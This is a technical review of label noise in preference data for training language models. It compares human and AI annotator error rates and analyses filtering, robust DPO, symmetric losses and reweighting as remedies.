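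For the two smaller reward models, the fitted curve explained about 99% of the variation in peak gain with clean labels and 95 to 96% with noisy labels. But a curve proportional to log M fitted the noisy results about as well, so the evidence for rapidly diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The peak gain also somewhat overstates what a developer could achieve, because the researchers used the gold reward to find the best number of responses, which a developer could not do.

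A good fit describes the shape of the curve, not its height, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced the gain. Aouad and colleagues report the gains from noisy labels only in plots. Combining their curve with the rule for how many more samples noisy labels require gives a rough estimate of the loss from random flips. The last column shows how much of the improvement from 600 to 300,000 clean comparisons would remain.

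| Random flips | Clean labels equivalent to 300,000 | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 192,000 | 94% |
| 20% | 108,000 | 86% |
| 30% | 48,000 | 74% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 52% |
| 45% | 3,000 | 29% |

Flipping a small share of the labels does little harm because additional labels bring diminishing returns. Flipping 10% of them is equivalent to losing 108,000 clean labels, but it reduces the improvement by only 6%. Bradley–Terry sampling puts most of its errors on close pairs, so its 33.6% noise rate should reduce the improvement by about 20%, compared with 32% for random flips at the same rate.

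The same calculation may help explain why Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their labellers. At a noise rate of 25%, training needs twice as many labels when the errors are random flips as when they fall on close pairs. But for a dataset of fixed size, the improvement would differ by only about a tenth between the two kinds of error, which is easy to miss in win rates.

The formula also implies that noisier labels call for less optimization. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), because optimizing less leaves some of the possible gain unused and optimizing more risks overoptimization. If 40% random flips make a dataset only as useful as a correctly labeled one 1/25 its size, K should fall by log 25, or about 3.2. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the best would then generate about 1/25 as many.

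## Comparison with human annotators

The usual alternative to labels from a reward model is to pay human annotators, who also make mistakes. Published error rates for people and models are similar, at roughly 15 to 40%, and model labels cost far less. People and models differ more in the kinds of mistakes they make than in how often they make them, and experiments have given conflicting results about which labels train the better model.

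### Measured noise rates

Gao and colleagues (2024) compiled the preference noise rates that earlier research had reported for people, prompted language models and reward models.

| Dataset | People | Prompted models | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot questions) | 19–37% | 15–34% | |
| Chatbot Arena (users' own questions) | | 22–36% | |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | | 22% | 21–27% |
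| Anthropic dialogues | | about 30% | |
| Meta's helpfulness and safety data | | about 41% | 36–37% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | | | 26% |
| WebGPT (answers to questions) | | | 35% |

The compilation describes noise as disagreement with the truth, for example with expert preferences, but every row uses other human judgements as the standard. In SHP, these are the votes of Reddit users. The noise rates therefore include mistakes in those judgements.

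Only MT-Bench has figures for both people and models. They come from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Two people agreed on 81% of pairs when both picked a winner, and on 63% when ties also counted. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often, on 85% and 66%. The human "noise rate" of 19% is the rate at which two people disagree. When they pick different winners, at most one is wrong, so this figure overstates how often each person is wrong.

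On Meta's data, reward models made fewer mistakes than prompted models, possibly because the reward models had learned from Meta's own labels and picked up any habits of its annotators.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives newer estimates, from 2026. It uses Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
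|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| Anthropic dialogues | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Human labels appear near both ends of this table, so we can conclude little from it about whether people or models are more accurate. Nobody checked the flagged labels against a better standard. A classifier that has learned a systematic error will not flag that error, and may also flag a correct label on an unusual example.

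The two highest rates may also come partly from the method, which judges one response at a time. The Anthropic dialogues have 321,600 samples, twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that each pair became one "good" and one "bad" response. But the chosen response to one prompt can be worse than the rejected response to another, so even correct comparisons would look inconsistent once split into separate labels.

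### People as both rival and yardstick

Human labels are what a reward model competes with, and they are also the usual test of its accuracy. To separate the two, suppose that a model mislabels a share m of pairs, a person mislabels a share h, and their mistakes are independent. The rule for combining independent sources of noise then gives their rate of agreement:

agreement = (1 − m)(1 − h) + mh

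Solving for m gives

m = (1 − h − agreement) / (1 − 2h)

A model that agrees with people on 65% of pairs is wrong on 35% only if people are never wrong. If people err on 25% of pairs, and the model's errors are independent of theirs, the model errs on 20% and is the better labeller.

| Human error rate, h | Model error rate at 65% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% |
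| 30% | 12.5% |
| 35% | 0% |

By the same reasoning, two people who agree on 81% of MT-Bench pairs would each err on about 11%, and a model that agrees with them on 85% would err on about 6%.

Human mistakes also make good and bad labellers look more alike, just as errors in test labels hide part of the damage from flipped training labels. Results in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern. The paper tested labellers on one set of pairs with real human preferences and on another where one response is objectively correct. The table gives the share of pairs on which each labeller disagreed with the test label.

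| Labeller | Human preferences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32.3% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Qwen3 version) | 29.4% | 24.9% |

The best and worst of these labellers differ by 10.7 points on correctness but only 6.4 on human preferences. Noise in the human labels would narrow the gap, but the two sets also contain different questions, which could also explain the difference.

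### Mistakes that people and models share

As in the *West-of-N* example, this calculation underestimates the model's error rate if people and models tend to mislabel the same pairs. Let q be the share of pairs that both mislabel. Then

agreement = 1 − m − h + 2q

With 65% agreement and a human error rate of 25%, the model's error rate is m = 10% + 2q, where q is the share of comparisons that both the model and the human label incorrectly. If their mistakes are independent, q is 5% and m is again 20%. If a shared bias toward long responses raises q to 10%, m rises to 30%, which makes the model less accurate than the human annotators.

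If we assume nothing about q, the model's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. So we can't tell from the model's agreement with people which labeller is better unless we also know how much their mistakes overlap.

A model's labels can also replace human labels as the reference. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 relabel Anthropic's human preference data four times, ignoring the original labels. They removed unusable pairs, such as those with an empty response, and kept the pairs on which at least three of the four answers matched. They then used these as a clean test set for ten reward models. On one set of helpfulness pairs, the reward models' accuracy ranged from 25%, far worse than guessing, to 80%.

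The two most accurate reward models overall, both called Starling, learned from GPT-4's rankings, so some of their lead may come from sharing GPT-4's preferences. In a separate check, however, the larger Starling model's scores followed human ratings reasonably well, while a weaker reward model's scores did not.

### AlpacaFarm's imitation of human labels

The most detailed early comparison is by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*. They wanted to let researchers develop training methods with simulated labels, then apply the best methods to human labels. They sampled pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions from a 7-billion-parameter language model and collected both human and simulated labels.

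The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers, selected from 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The 10,000 labels cost $3,000, or $300 per thousand. Simulated labels cost $6 to $12 per thousand, depending on the version.

The researchers created 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, the prompt format, the examples in the prompt and the number of pairs per request. This pool agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs. Another person agreed with that majority on 66%, and the best single GPT-4 prompt agreed with it on 68%.

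A majority of three people makes fewer mistakes than one person, which affects the error estimate. If all pairs were equally hard and all mistakes independent, 66% agreement would mean that each person errs on about 26% of pairs and the majority on about 17%. The simulated pool would then err on about 27%, almost the same rate as one person.

Human and simulated annotators differed in consistency. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as the rate at which one annotation disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for humans, 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt, and 0.26 for the pool of 13 simulated annotators. Randomly flipping 25% of the pool's labels raised its rate to 0.43.

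Flipping 25% of the labels made the simulated labels more variable (0.43) than human ones (0.35). If every pair has the same chance of a minority vote, that chance is about 20% in the unflipped pool. Under this assumption, flipping 25% of the labels should produce the measured variability, and flipping about 12% would have matched the human figure.

The added noise was meant to make the simulated labels reproduce the overoptimization seen with human labels, where stronger optimization against the trained reward model first raised the win rate and then lowered it. The noisy labels did reproduce this pattern, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. A researcher using the GPT-4 labels would have greatly overestimated how hard it was safe to optimize. They would also have ranked picking the best of 1,024 responses well above reinforcement learning, when it ranked below reinforcement learning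 with human labels.

The noisy simulation worked well for comparing training methods. Win rates from the simulation and from human annotators had a rank correlation of 0.98 across 11 systems, some of which the researchers had not trained.

### Labels for imitation and labels for training

Dubois and colleagues then tested whether people would like the outputs of a model trained on simulated labels. Human judges compared these outputs with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

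| Training | Win rate, human judges |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |
| Best of 16 responses, human labels | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning on single-prompt GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Training on the noisy labels brought no improvement, although they matched the dynamics of human data better than the GPT-4 labels did. Developers should reproduce human annotators' inconsistency if they want to predict what will happen with human annotators, but leave it out if they want a good model, because flipping labels only removes information.

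The size of the loss is plausible. By the rule for random flips, 10,000 labels with 25% flipped are about as useful as 2,500 unflipped ones. That is close to the minimum of about 2,000 that reward models needed in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiment, though the models and data were different. Flipping 25% of the labels overshot human variability, so a closer imitation of people would probably have caused a smaller loss.

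Human labels produced the best model, although they were more variable than the GPT-4 labels. The judges were also crowdworkers, so a model trained on human labels could have learned tastes that its judges shared. One such taste was for longer responses, which both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred. Picking the best of 16 responses increased the average length from 278 to 570 characters. The standard errors of similar win rates in the study are about 1.7 points, so the human labels' five-point lead over GPT-4 labels is only modestly larger than chance would explain.

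The comparison also held the number of labels fixed rather than the budget. The $3,000 spent on human labels would have bought 500,000 simulated labels at $6 per thousand. Even with 25% flipped, those would be about as informative as 125,000 unflipped ones, though any bias in the simulated annotators would remain.

### Is human error random and model error systematic?

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that human feedback is commonly described as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. AlpacaFarm's variability figures support the claim about noise. The claim that human labels have low bias is harder to defend, since the crowdworkers also favoured long responses.

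AlpacaFarm had both simulated judges and people compare some of the same outputs, which helps to separate noise from bias. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. GPT-4 had a win rate of 79% with the simulated judges and 70% with people, while Davinci001, a weaker model, had 24% with the simulated judges and 33% with people. We would expect both differences if people made more random mistakes. But an untuned LLaMA model had a win rate of 11% with the simulated judges and 7% with people. Extra random error can't explain a rate further from 50%, so the two kinds of judge must also have had different preferences.

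Human mistakes are also spread unevenly. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 annotators in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, and found a reliable majority and a substantial minority whose labels deserved less weight. The estimate depends on how well each person's labels fit what the model has learned, so an annotator with unusual but sincere preferences may appear unreliable.

Time pressure can make people's errors more systematic. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used small language models and people working under time limits to imitate unreliable labellers. They argue that both tend to make mistakes because of faulty reasoning or social biases rather than chance. If so, hurried human labels could do the same lasting harm as labels from a biased reward model.

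### Training results since AlpacaFarm

Reviews generally conclude that AI labels can replace human ones on some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, says that AI labels can match human labels for summarization and dialogue at much lower cost, but inherit many of their problems. This conclusion is based largely on a 2024 experiment at Google, in which human judges showed no statistically significant preference between models trained on the two kinds of labels. According to the compilation by Gao and colleagues, the AI labels in that work disagreed with human ones on 22% of the summary pairs. That much disagreement evidently does not have to make a model noticeably worse.

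A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the models were equally good, and other tasks can give different results. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* also describes work in which AI feedback made a model less harmful but sometimes less correct.

Even very small models can be useful labellers. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trained a weak language model on human labels for some preference pairs, had it label the remaining pairs, and used the result to train a stronger model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) repeated this in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* with labellers of 125 million and about 500 million parameters. They trained each labeller on 30% of a human dataset, then trained a stronger model on the other 70%, using either the original human labels or the labeller's. Both versions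 used the same pairs, so only the labels differed.

The small models' labels gave better results than the human labels on Anthropic's harmlessness data and on its combined harmlessness and helpfulness data, but not on the helpfulness data alone. Training only on the 30% of pairs the labeller was most confident about gave better results than the human labels on all three datasets.

A model trained on human labels can label more accurately than people do, because training averages out random mistakes. Suppose that people mislabel 25% of pairs at random, and that a small model trained on their labels mislabels only 15%. Replacing the human labels with the model's would lower the error rate by 10 percentage points. But the model would agree with fresh human labels on only 67.5% of pairs, so testing it against them would overstate its error rate. Relabelling would not remove any systematic human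 bias.

The results of Afzali and colleagues should be read with some caution. They ran each setting once and used a reward model to judge the outputs. They measured how often a trained model beat its starting model, which had itself learned to imitate responses chosen by either people or the small labeller. If the starting models differed in quality, a higher win rate would not always mean a better final model. They also trained for five passes over the data, which gives a model time to memorize individual human mistakes.

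Ye and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about weak labellers. They used a 2- or 7-billion-parameter model to supervise a larger one on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The small model supplied both the example answers for the first stage of training and the preference labels for DPO. The first stage worked fairly well, and the larger model became more accurate than the small one. DPO on the small model's labels then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse.

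On the mathematics task, the researchers replaced the weak labels with labels based on the known answers. DPO then improved the same starting model, so the weak labels were at least part of the problem. With the weak labels, DPO needed a strong drift penalty to avoid overoptimization, but this penalty also prevented the large changes needed to correct errors from the first stage.

These findings are compatible if the quality of a weak labeller depends on the task. A small model may learn which of two replies people find more polite or helpful, but it can't reliably identify the correct solution to a problem it can't solve. The evaluations also differed. Ye and colleagues checked mathematics and code against correct answers, whereas a reward model used as a judge may share the labeller's mistakes and so miss them.

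Human and AI judges can also appear to disagree because they use ties differently. In a small blind test, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. A majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%. A majority of human annotators preferred the trained model on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%. Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of the AI decisions and 85% of the human ones. The annotators were not experts, and the paper treats the test only as a rough check.

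Some recent projects build training data without human annotators. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) assembled 1.25 million prompts and reference answers for RLHF this way, but still had people rank responses for one of its test sets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human annotators could use search engines and leading language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the result human annotation, but comparing a model with these labels means comparing it with people who may have consulted a similar model.

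### Robot tasks where people contradict the reward

In simulated robotics, human labels can be checked against the task reward, which doesn't depend on human judgement. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this for two datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the task reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper concludes that the human annotations are exceptionally noisy and limit what its training method can achieve.

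Random labels would contradict the reward only half the time, so careless clicking can't produce a 60% contradiction rate unless the datasets are so small that chance explains the difference. People may have judged something else, such as whether the hand moved smoothly, or the reward may be a poor measure of what looks like success in a short clip.

The training results also cast doubt on the idea that 60% of these labels are wrong. When Yang and colleagues flipped labels in a different robot task, performance fell sharply as the noise rate approached 50%. Yet on the pen datasets, their method scored 70 and 89 with human labels, and an older method scored 76 and 75. The robots may have learned mostly from the recorded movements, which the method partly imitates in the pen tasks. The researchers avoided similar datasets for their main tests because robots can learn good behaviour from them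 even with poor rewards.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels more directly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. The labels came either from the majority choice of 50 people for each pair of clips or from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher task reward. In both cases, training used ten rounds of 100 labels. In the table, a score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the task reward itself.

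| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round on the same clips | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Until the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People gave better guidance at the start, when the robot's movements were close to random, even though the score is based on the same reward the program used for its labels. The program did better at the end, when the clips all resembled the target behaviour and, the researchers suggest, people found them hard to tell apart. The robot that learned to walk from human labels was actually running, since both its feet left the ground.

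People and the program did not need to agree closely for the results to be similar. Until the last round, the robots performed almost equally well with either set of labels on all three tasks, although human labels matched the program's less often for standing than for walking. A single noise rate measured against the task reward would not show this, or that the quality of human labels changed during training.

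### Labels without a stable preference

All these comparisons assume that an annotator has a preference, which the label records correctly or incorrectly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed opinions on the spot that depended on how the question was worded. Annotators may also understand "helpful" differently, with one looking for information and another for emotional support.

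The researchers looked for people who had rated similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 20% of these repeated judgements differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% did. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated two differently worded requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

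They also examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. The 25 ratings without a real preference are 57% of these inconsistent ratings, not of all annotations.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such inconsistency skews ratings in one direction. They are answering the objection that it is ordinary noise, which would average out over many labels or could be absorbed by a more flexible statistical model. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These results are good evidence that the inconsistent ratings don't scatter around the same average as the others.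 They don't show that the new verdicts are more accurate, because the remaining annotators may be consistently too strict.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators' inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and type of content. They use this to argue against a simpler explanation, inattention, which better screening would fix. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a developer could not easily exclude inconsistent annotators in advance.

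Critics could also say that developers already get good models from human labels, and that the problem may be rare or harmless in practice. The researchers concede more to this objection, accepting that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response do reflect stable preferences, and that nobody has yet shown how common the problem is in other datasets. Whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model is also an open question.

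Their evidence comes from ratings of single items, which limits what it implies for pairwise labels. Someone who rates everything 30 points lower on a bad day can still choose the same response from every pair. But when a person has no view about either response, a forced choice produces a label that doesn't reflect a preference.

When human annotators choose at random between equally good responses, a reward model judged against their labels looks less accurate than it is. Suppose they do this on 30% of pairs and err on 10% of the others. A reward model that always identified the better response where one exists would agree with them on only 78% of pairs, for an apparent noise rate of 22%. On the pairs with no better response, replacing people with a reward model would make the labels more consistent but no more correct, and a model trained on those labels could learn the reward model's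 arbitrary choices as if they were human preferences.

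## Filtering, corrected losses and a few human labels

A developer who suspects that labels are wrong can discard the doubtful ones, train with a loss that allows for errors, or pay people to check a sample. Discarding labels works when errors cluster on closely matched pairs, and a corrected loss works when errors contradict the pattern in the other labels. Neither method can remove a consistent bias, such as favoring long responses, because correcting it requires information from outside the labels.

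### Discarding doubtful pairs

Gao and colleagues tested filtering on their three simulated labellers. They defined the confidence of a pair as the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, and trained only on pairs above a threshold. Since new pairs can be expensive, they did not replace the discarded ones, and a higher threshold left fewer labels to train on.

A threshold of 0.8 requires a margin of at least 1.39, and it removed more than half of the data. With the stochastic and Gaussian-noise labellers, win rates still rose significantly at every noise rate and on both tasks. With random flips, filtering didn't help, because the share of wrong labels was the same at every threshold. A threshold of 0.99 lowered win rates for all three labellers. If margins are normally distributed with the spread that fits the published settings, only about 3% of the summarization pairs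 and almost none of the dialogue pairs would pass the 0.99 threshold.

Under the same normal model, 0.8 keeps about 52% of pairs on the summarization task and lowers a Gaussian-noise labeller's error rate from 25% to 13%. This may explain why 0.8 worked, since DPO learns wider margins from cleaner labels.

The test is flawed because the researchers computed confidence from the gold reward. A developer who had the gold reward could correct every wrong label. In practice, developers have to compute confidence from the same approximate reward that produced the labels.

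If the approximate reward model's errors are independent and normal, dropping the half of pairs with the narrowest approximate margins removes as many label errors as dropping the half with the narrowest true margins, because the formula for the noise rate is symmetric in the two margins. Either choice takes a labeller from 25% wrong to 12.5%. The threshold needs adjusting, however, because errors widen the approximate margins and make the labeller overconfident. In the summarization example, a label with a stated confidence of 80% would be right only 68% of the time. It is safer to choose what share of pairs to keep, or to calibrate the confidence on some checked labels.

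Filtering by a labeller's own judgement fails when its errors are systematic. The earlier labeller, which scores responses by quality plus half their length, gets 14.8% of pairs wrong. Keeping only the half of pairs with the widest approximate margins lowers the noise rate to about 2%. But every remaining label still agrees with the biased score, so the trained model is no better, even though the dataset looks much cleaner.

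### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Random flips need a different remedy. If the flip rate e is known, the training loss can cancel their average effect. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, write C for the ordinary loss under the correct label and R for the loss under the reversed one. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − e)C − eR. With probability e it is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − e)R − eC. The average is

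(1 − e)[(1 − e)C − eR] + e[(1 − e)R − eC] = [(1 − e)² − e²]C = (1 − 2e)C

The R terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves C, the loss that correct labels would have given.

The average is right, but individual values vary more as e approaches 50%. For the DPO loss, R − C equals the model's margin m, so the variance that the flips cause is

e(1 − e)m² / (1 − 2e)²

With a margin of 1, C is 0.31. The standard deviation around it is 0.67 at a flip rate of 20%, 2.4 at 40% and 5.0 at 45%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give a variance that stays bounded, but they calculate it before dividing by 1 − 2e, when the signal has also shrunk. They also prove that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data. Random flips increase the number of labels that ordinary training needs by the same factor, so the correction does not recover the lost information.

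Robust DPO does recover the size of the margins. Suppose people prefer response A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1, and 20% of labels are then flipped. A now wins 64% of the recorded comparisons, and ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 0.57, while robust DPO settles at 1. An older variant, conservative DPO, replaces each hard label with a soft label of 1 − e (here 0.8), which shrinks the margin further, to 0.34.

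A wrong estimate of e distorts the margin. In the same example, with a true flip rate of 20%, robust DPO would learn the following margins.

| Assumed flip rate | Learned margin (true margin 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.71 |
| 40% | grows without limit |

The loss has no minimum once the assumed noise rate exceeds the share of labels that go against the majority, which is 36% here. A similar problem can arise even when the assumed rate is right. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that each label pushes the margin as hard as it would in ordinary DPO, plus an extra e/(1 − 2e), where e is the assumed rate. The ordinary push fades as the model fits the label, but the extra push stays constant, at 2 for a rate of 40%. The extra pushes from right and wrong labels balance on average, but not within a pair that has only one label, and a large network can fit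 each pair individually.

### Building the flips into the prediction

Another correction leaves the labels alone and changes what the model predicts. If P is the model's probability for the recorded label before any flip, then the probability of seeing that label after random flips is (1 − e)P + e(1 − P). Training minimizes

loss = −log[(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)]

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss as biased because its average over the label flips differs from the clean loss. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss up to a constant and calls it unbiased because it has the correct minimizer. Both descriptions are correct. With unlimited data, the two losses have the same best margin whenever that margin is finite.

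But they treat surprising labels very differently. Suppose e is 20% and a label contradicts the model by a margin of 3. The gradient towards that label, measured with respect to the margin, is 0.95 for ordinary DPO, 1.29 for robust DPO and only 0.12 for the loss of Wang and colleagues. That last loss in effect treats the label as a probable mistake, which protects the model from memorizing wrong labels but also makes the model's own early errors harder to correct.

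Wang and colleagues prove that if people would always choose the better response without flips, overestimating e is harmless with their loss. A precise estimate would then be unnecessary. But when people would split 73 to 27 even without flips, overestimating e inflates the margin exactly as in the table above. At an assumed rate of 40%, the loss stays finite, but the best margin is still infinite.

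### Losses that don't need the flip rate

A symmetric loss avoids the estimate altogether. For a model's margin z in favour of the recorded label, it satisfies ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K, where K is a constant. Under random flips the average loss is then

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

For some losses, label flips only shrink the loss and add a constant, and neither change moves the minimum. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), which is the probability the model gives to the opposite label. The logistic loss in DPO does not have this property.

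A symmetric loss recovers the order of responses but not the size of the margins between them. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves that the right order is enough for a language model to improve on its starting point, given unlimited data and label flips that do not depend on the pair. How much it improves can still depend on the margins.

The paper first tested the losses on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher true reward. With 20% of labels flipped, a model trained with the logistic loss ordered 73.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 85.6% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% flipped, the scores were 58.3% and 68.8%. The gap without flips was only 1.4 points, so most of the sigmoid loss's advantage came from resisting noise.

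### Conflicting results for robust DPO

In their main test, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of 10,000 labels and gave robust DPO the correct flip rate. Reviews from robust DPO scored 0.99 on average, the same as with clean labels, while those from ordinary DPO scored 0.88. They had first removed pairs with a narrow reward margin, so the flips were almost the only source of error.

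Later comparisons have conflicting results. The table shows win rates from two studies that flipped 40% of labels at random and trained versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column is for the loss each study proposes, which is the sigmoid loss in the second study.

| Study and dataset | DPO | Robust DPO | Proposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Anthropic dialogues | 69.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
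| Wang and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 56.1% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| *On Symmetric Losses*, Anthropic dialogues | 79.6% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| *On Symmetric Losses*, UltraFeedback | 55.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO gained nothing in the second study, even though it was given the exact flip rate. That study used the same drift penalty for every method, while Wang and colleagues searched for each method's best settings, which may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that not all of robust DPO's gain came from correcting the added flips, because on Reddit summaries it beat ordinary DPO by 13.7 points with no flips added. Correcting errors in the original labels may explain some of that lead, but robust DPO also pushes harder on every pair, which alone could raise its win rate.

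### Flip rates that differ between pairs

A single flip rate does not fit a labeller that errs mostly on difficult pairs, so Xu and colleagues give each pair its own rate e in the loss −log[(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)]. A small logistic model predicts e from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and the margin between them in the language model's implicit reward. After a warm-up, training alternates between the language model and the logistic model. If the predicted rate for a pair exceeds 50%, training favours the opposite of the recorded label.

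Their method was much more accurate than DPO under feature-based flips, which DPO had learned almost as if they were a rule. With 40% of labels flipped on the dataset where one response is usually clearly better, it ordered 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for DPO and 56.8% for robust DPO. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 70.8%, 51.9% and 47.7%, respectively.

These results are close to a best case. The simulated flips came from a logistic rule on the same family of features. Even when the researchers created a mismatch by restricting their flip model to length, length was still part of the rule. When they added no flips, the method raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate at 67%.

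The flip model also cannot represent a bias towards long responses. Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two responses swap places, such as the absolute difference in length. The model can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that the mistakes favour the longer response. Wang and colleagues suggest using a single flip rate, at least as high as that of the worst pair, instead of estimating it. No permitted rate is high enough in the length example, because the labeller gets some pairs wrong every time and the rate must be below 50%.

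Reweighting is another way to handle flips that vary between pairs. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, start from the margin that DPO learns on a pair, log[q/(1 − q)], where q is the share of labels for A after flips. If labels for A have weight w_A and labels for B have weight w_B, the learned margin becomes

log[q/(1 − q)] + log(w_A/w_B)

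The right weights cancel the shift. In the example with a true margin of 1 and a learned margin of 0.57, labels for A need 1.54 times the weight of labels for B. But calculating that ratio requires the clean preference, which the developer is trying to learn.

With a trusted set of labels, one could choose the weights that give the best results on that set. Qu and colleagues avoid the need for one by translating each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then choosing weights under which the model's preference between the two responses changes little. They report gains over several versions of DPO, mostly at medium and high rates of random flips. Consistency is a reasonable sign that a model has not memorized accidental errors, but a consistent model may still have learned systematic ones. For example, a model that favours long responses will still favour them after the translation.

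### Estimating the flip rate from the labels

Most of these corrections need a value for e. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10 to 40% on Anthropic's dialogue data and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Those labels also contain errors, but random errors in a large test set do not change which model scores highest.

The flip rate can also be estimated directly, because random flips affect even the easiest pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement disappears as the margin widens, so if 5% of labels contradict a well-fitted reward model on the pairs with the widest margins, about 5% of labels were probably flipped. The estimate has to use pairs that the reward model did not train on, because a flexible model can fit the flipped labels, which makes the rate look too low.

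*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida et al., 2026) used this method on experts' choices between crystals. The experts looked for flat bands, a feature of a material's electronic structure that can signal unusual magnetism or superconductivity. The researchers split the comparisons behind 3,504 labels into five parts, fitted a reward to four and estimated the flip rate on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been held out once. The estimated flip rate was about 5%.

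A standard numerical score for flat bands disagreed with 21% of the votes, which would be the noise rate if the score were the true reward. But when ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, 44 of the 45 pairings of experts disagreed less often than they would have if their errors relative to the score were independent. The experts apparently shared a criterion that the score missed, such as whether a band is flat over only part of its range.

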